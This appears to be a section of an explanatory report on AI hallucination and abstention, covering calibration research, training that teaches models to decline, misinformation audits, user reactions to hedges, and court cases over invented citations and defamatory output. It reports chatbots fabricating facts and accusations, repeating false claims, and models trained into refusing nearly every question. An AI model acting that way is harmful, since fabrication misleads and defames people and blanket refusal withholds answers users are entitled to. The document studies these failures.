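All of these problems have answers. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when a question doesn't have one, for instance because it omits necessary information or rests on a false premise. Training models to reason worsened their abstention by 24% on average, even in fields that the training had covered. Letting models reason for longer also worsened abstention, because they used the extra text to invent the missing information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes the problem to training that rewards only correct final answers, which teaches a model to always give one. Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong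 create the same incentive.

The 24% figure averages only two pairs of models, and reasoning models don't all behave this way. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but only GPT-5-mini often declined to answer on SimpleQA, where the questions do have answers.

### Is a stated percentage worth anything?

The confidence a chatbot states can differ greatly from its internal probabilities, which users don't see. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model lacked the information to answer certain questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, the model got 63% of questions right. Its stated confidence had a ranking score of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37,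 exactly what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. But the probabilities it computed for the words of those same answers had a ranking score of 0.72, so they contained information about its likely mistakes that its stated percentages did not convey.

Damani and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the percentages RLHF-trained models stated were better calibrated than the probabilities they computed. Post-training can distort either measure, so a stated "90%" means little until someone has checked that model's percentages against how often it is right. Both studies tested numbers rather than the phrases OpenAI prefers, such as "I think" and "it might be", which readers may interpret in different ways.

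### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward so that stated confidence counted too. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The model earns:

c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% and 0.19 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward peaks at p² when the stated confidence q equals p. A model that is 60% likely to be right therefore averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The first term, which rewards correctness, prevents the model from doing well by giving only wrong answers at 0% confidence.

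| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training the model to report its confidence honestly lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, the trained model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

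### Training models to decline

A model trained this way still answers every question, so its operator has to choose a confidence threshold and withhold the answers below it. The alternative is to train the model itself to say "I don't know".

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B either to answer or to output "IDK", with penalties matching a threshold stated in the prompt. In the other, they left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong to choose which to release. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Declining every question scores zero.

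| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
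| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Compared with the untrained model, the selector cut wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions from about 34 to between 4 and 5, and right answers from about 45 to 26. At these thresholds, avoiding the wrong answers is worth losing the right ones, but it would not be if the penalty for a wrong answer were low.

On NQ-Open, whose questions it had not trained on, the selector still did worse than if it had declined every question. Strict grading explains part of this. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right, and correcting the grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004.

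The comparison between the two approaches isn't fair, because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run trained on 504. The reinforcement learning results also varied so much from run to run that Terven and colleagues could not establish which variant was best. They do identify one obstacle, which arises because this kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every response attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing about when to decline.

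A worse failure is a model that learns to decline every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens when the reward includes a penalty for errors. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training makes the model decline more often. The decision to decline depends partly on parameters that all questions share, so the model also declines more of the easy ones. Soon it hardly ever answers, so it rarely earns the points that would teach it to answer the easy questions again.

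A model can learn to stop answering even when developers add the usual term that pulls it back towards its original behaviour. If the model answers with probability s, both the reward signal and the pull are multiplied by s(1 − s), which approaches zero as s does. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 test questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

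A high penalty for wrong answers may not make a model as cautious as its designers want. One common reinforcement learning method rescales the rewards within each group of responses. Once a group contains at most one attempted answer, the rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 9 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

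Training can avoid this collapse. Che and colleagues chose a training mix in which answering everything loses points, and they made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They note that TruthRL, a 2025 method with a penalty of 1, reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. Bottman and Oblomkov found that payoffs matter in a similar way when "I don't know" earns points. Their model solved about 70% of a set of grade-school math problems before this training. By their rule, it will not collapse as long as abstaining earns less than 70% of the points for a right answer, and none of their runs below that threshold collapsed.

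Che and colleagues propose a remedy close to Damani and colleagues' method. The model answers every question during training and reports its confidence, and its reward depends on both. A confidence threshold for answering applies only once the model is in use. They would give correctness more weight than confidence, because with equal weights the model has no incentive to improve on questions it always gets wrong. Under this scheme, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read its confidence from its internal state and did not test whether it could express that confidence in words.

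Nearly all of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial systems can do better. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a frontier model can decline often while still answering questions it can get right. We cannot tell from the scores which kind of training achieved this.

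## What user studies and legal cases show about confident errors

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's proposed remedy, having models decline to answer when uncertainty is high, would fail because it would drive users away. People are used to getting a confident answer to almost anything. According to a summary of the article, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing expects that users would soon become frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. Estimating uncertainty also takes computation, and although better chips may make it more affordable, it would still cost more than guessing.

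The argument is strongest for competition between companies. A refusal disappoints the user immediately, while a confident wrong answer looks like a right one until someone checks it. A company that tracks user satisfaction will therefore notice the disappointment refusals cause and miss much of the harm from errors. If it makes its chatbot more cautious and its rivals don't, it may lose customers even though the caution was good for them.

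Xing's 30% is hypothetical, though, and the number of refusals people see depends on what they ask. Even with a cautious model like Gemini 4 Carbon, users should see far fewer refusals in everyday use than in benchmark tests. The amount of computation also depends on the method. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check needs extra calls to the model, whereas Damani and colleagues' trained model gives its confidence in the same response as its answer.

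### Chatbots that stopped declining

Chatbots have become less willing to decline to answer, at least on news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests the leading chatbots with prompts built around false claims. The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking figures for the two Augusts are 100% minus the other two rows.

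| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

NewsGuard describes the change between the two Augusts as a structural trade-off in which the chatbots stopped declining to answer but repeated more falsehoods. Per hundred prompts, refusals fell by 31, while debunkings rose by 14 and false claims by 17. If a debunking earns one point and a refusal earns zero, the change was an improvement only if a repeated falsehood loses less than about 0.8 points.

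The July figures weaken the case for a trade-off. By then, refusals had fallen by 26 percentage points, but false claims had risen by only 2. From July to August, false claims rose by 15 points while refusals fell by only 5. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in July and 10 in August, but a difference of one chatbot can't account for a rise that large.

Some of the errors must have a cause other than fewer refusals. Perplexity, a search chatbot, refused none of the false claims in August 2024 and debunked them all, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time, according to The Decoder. The chatbots hardly ever declined to answer that month, but Claude repeated only 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also given their chatbots access to the web during the year, which can expose a model to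 the falsehoods it should reject.

None of these percentages applies to ordinary questions. NewsGuard chooses controversial news topics for its audits and calls them red-teaming, meaning the testers try to make a system fail.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared how chatbots and search engines handled foreign propaganda. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The measure differs too much from NewsGuard's earlier one to show whether chatbots had improved since 2025. The case for abstention assumes that a person who hears "I don't know" can find something better elsewhere. This result complicates that case because search engines, the obvious place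 to look, did worse on these topics.

### How people react to a hedge

A chatbot can also answer and add a warning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it. The table gives a selection from the paper.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
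| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

How often people relied on an answer depended heavily on its wording. They treated the weakest hedges almost like refusals, even "not 100% sure", which is also true of someone who is 95% sure. All the phrases at 8% or below also contain "maybe", which may explain much of the effect. "I would answer it's" expresses no particular confidence, yet people relied on it as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". A model that leaves out its doubts may therefore come across as fairly confident.

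Few of the phrases produced reliance between 10% and 50%, so a model that is 30% sure would have few phrases that lead people to rely on it about 30% of the time. This is a problem for OpenAI's preference for phrases over percentages. However, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Every figure is a multiple of four, as it would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. In a group that size, the difference between 52% and 68% is only four people.

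Lower reliance helps people only if the model hedges on its wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and people rely on them at the rates the study found, 96% for answers the model calls certain and 4% for those it hedges with "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

| How the model hedges | Right answers people rely on | Wrong answers people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58 | 38 |
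| 40 hedges, placed at random | 36 | 24 |
| 40 hedges, 32 of them on wrong answers | 50 | 9 |

When hedges are placed at random, people use fewer answers, but 40% of the answers they use are still wrong. Well-placed hedges cut that share to about 15%. The benefit therefore depends on how well a model's verbal confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and models vary widely in this.

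The model that never hedges gives people the largest number of right answers and never sounds unsure, so they may well like it best, as Xing predicts. But they would also act on four times as many wrong answers as they would with the model whose hedges are well placed. Xing's argument is about which product people will choose, and it could be correct even if they would be better off with another one.

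### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, so they should be among the users least vulnerable to confident errors. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

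Lawyers who file false AI-generated material can face severe penalties. A federal judge in New York ended a case early as a sanction against a lawyer whose filings contained false citations generated by AI. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

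We can't use the database to estimate how often AI makes up citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many of those were sound. It also omits every fake citation that no court noticed or mentioned. The count could triple if models got worse, if more lawyers used them, or if opponents and judges checked more carefully. Each case also involves two failures, because the model invented a citation and the lawyer didn't look it up.

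Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford used a fixed set of questions to test legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, which vendors promote as more reliable than ordinary chatbots. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study came out in 2025, so those rates may not hold for current tools, but they show that retrieval alone did not remove the need to check answers.

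### Do warnings protect developers?

Those sanctions fell on the people who used the AI. Several people and companies have instead tried to hold the developer responsible for the text its model generated about them. The developers have often replied that they warned users about errors.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT while researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then pasted a link to the document, and ChatGPT correctly abstained, replying that it couldn't access the internet or read the file. But Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the summary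 was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a cutoff date, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had the real complaint to compare.
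- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. His argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would sometimes hallucinate would have made it liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, he also had to meet the stricter standard of actual malice, and he did not.
- **Harm.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

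The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings, but the case doesn't show which ones mattered, because Riehl received both specific warnings about this document and general warnings about all output, and he was unusually well placed to spot the error. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not", and argued that a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not defeat a libel claim, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but notes that if general disclaimers are enough, such lawsuits are pointless.

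Later cases involve readers who know less than Riehl did. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him, and that other people believed them. Google argued, among other things, that its tools explicitly warned users about possible errors, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Despite these warnings, the judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026)). At this stage, a court normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The judge did not find Google liable and left several novel questions for later, as Claims Journal (2026) reported.

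People can also challenge false AI answers under European data-protection law. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, citing the accuracy rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (noyb, 2025). The group argues that telling users to check important information can't replace the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy (Euronews, 2025).

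Abstention might not satisfy noyb either. One of its lawyers objects to companies that hide false information from users while their systems "internally still process" it (noyb's *AI hallucinations*). That objection applies to a model that has stored a false story but doesn't output it. It applies less well if, as in the birthday example, the model has learned almost nothing about the person and generates a false story when asked. Then there may be no false record to correct, and declining to answer would remove the problem.

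The clearest ruling against a developer came from a regional court in Munich in May 2026. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had said that two related publishing companies were known for dubious business practices and subscription traps, confusing them with unrelated firms. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it made claims that none of the linked pages contained (LG München I, 2026). It banned most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

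Google argued in court that users know they shouldn't trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it. They added that readers had no reason to check, because nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. They also observed that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link. This last point is awkward for any developer that promotes a product as a way to save time but relies on a general warning to verify everything.

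Google might have lost even if its overview had hedged. German law generally treats a conclusion as opinion if an average reader can see that it is conjecture, and it protects opinions more strongly than false factual claims. But the Munich court classified some of Google's statements as opinions and banned them anyway, because they were based on false facts. It also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

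The Munich case differs from the Georgia case partly in the remedy sought. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted a court order for Google to stop, which under German law requires no fault. German courts also disagree with each other. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026)).

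So far, the law gives developers only a weak reason to express uncertainty about the particular answers that warrant it. The Georgia ruling favours warnings in general, and a blanket disclaimer is the easiest to add. But a disclaimer attached to every answer can't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, advises developers to warn users in particular when a model lacks access to the information they asked for, which would be more useful. In these cases, declining to answer would have been safest for the developer, since nobody sued over a refusal. Liability thus counters the commercial pressure to answer, but it could also make developers too cautious. Grünecker, also a law firm, warns that holding search companies responsible for every generated statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

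### A standard for negligent falsehoods

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans and colleagues, took a more direct approach by proposing standards against negligent falsehoods. A false statement would breach the standard if proper care would have prevented it. Negligence is a helpful concept because nobody has to show that a model intended to deceive, and not every mistake counts as an offence. ChatGPT's summary for Riehl looks like a good candidate for a breach, since he had just received a reply that ChatGPT couldn't read the document.

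Proper care is hard to define. Walters lost on negligence partly because he couldn't show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts led the industry. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard itself and so will probably always meet it. An outside body could set the standard instead, but it would have to decide how likely an answer must be to be right before a model may state it as fact, and no single confidence threshold suits every use.
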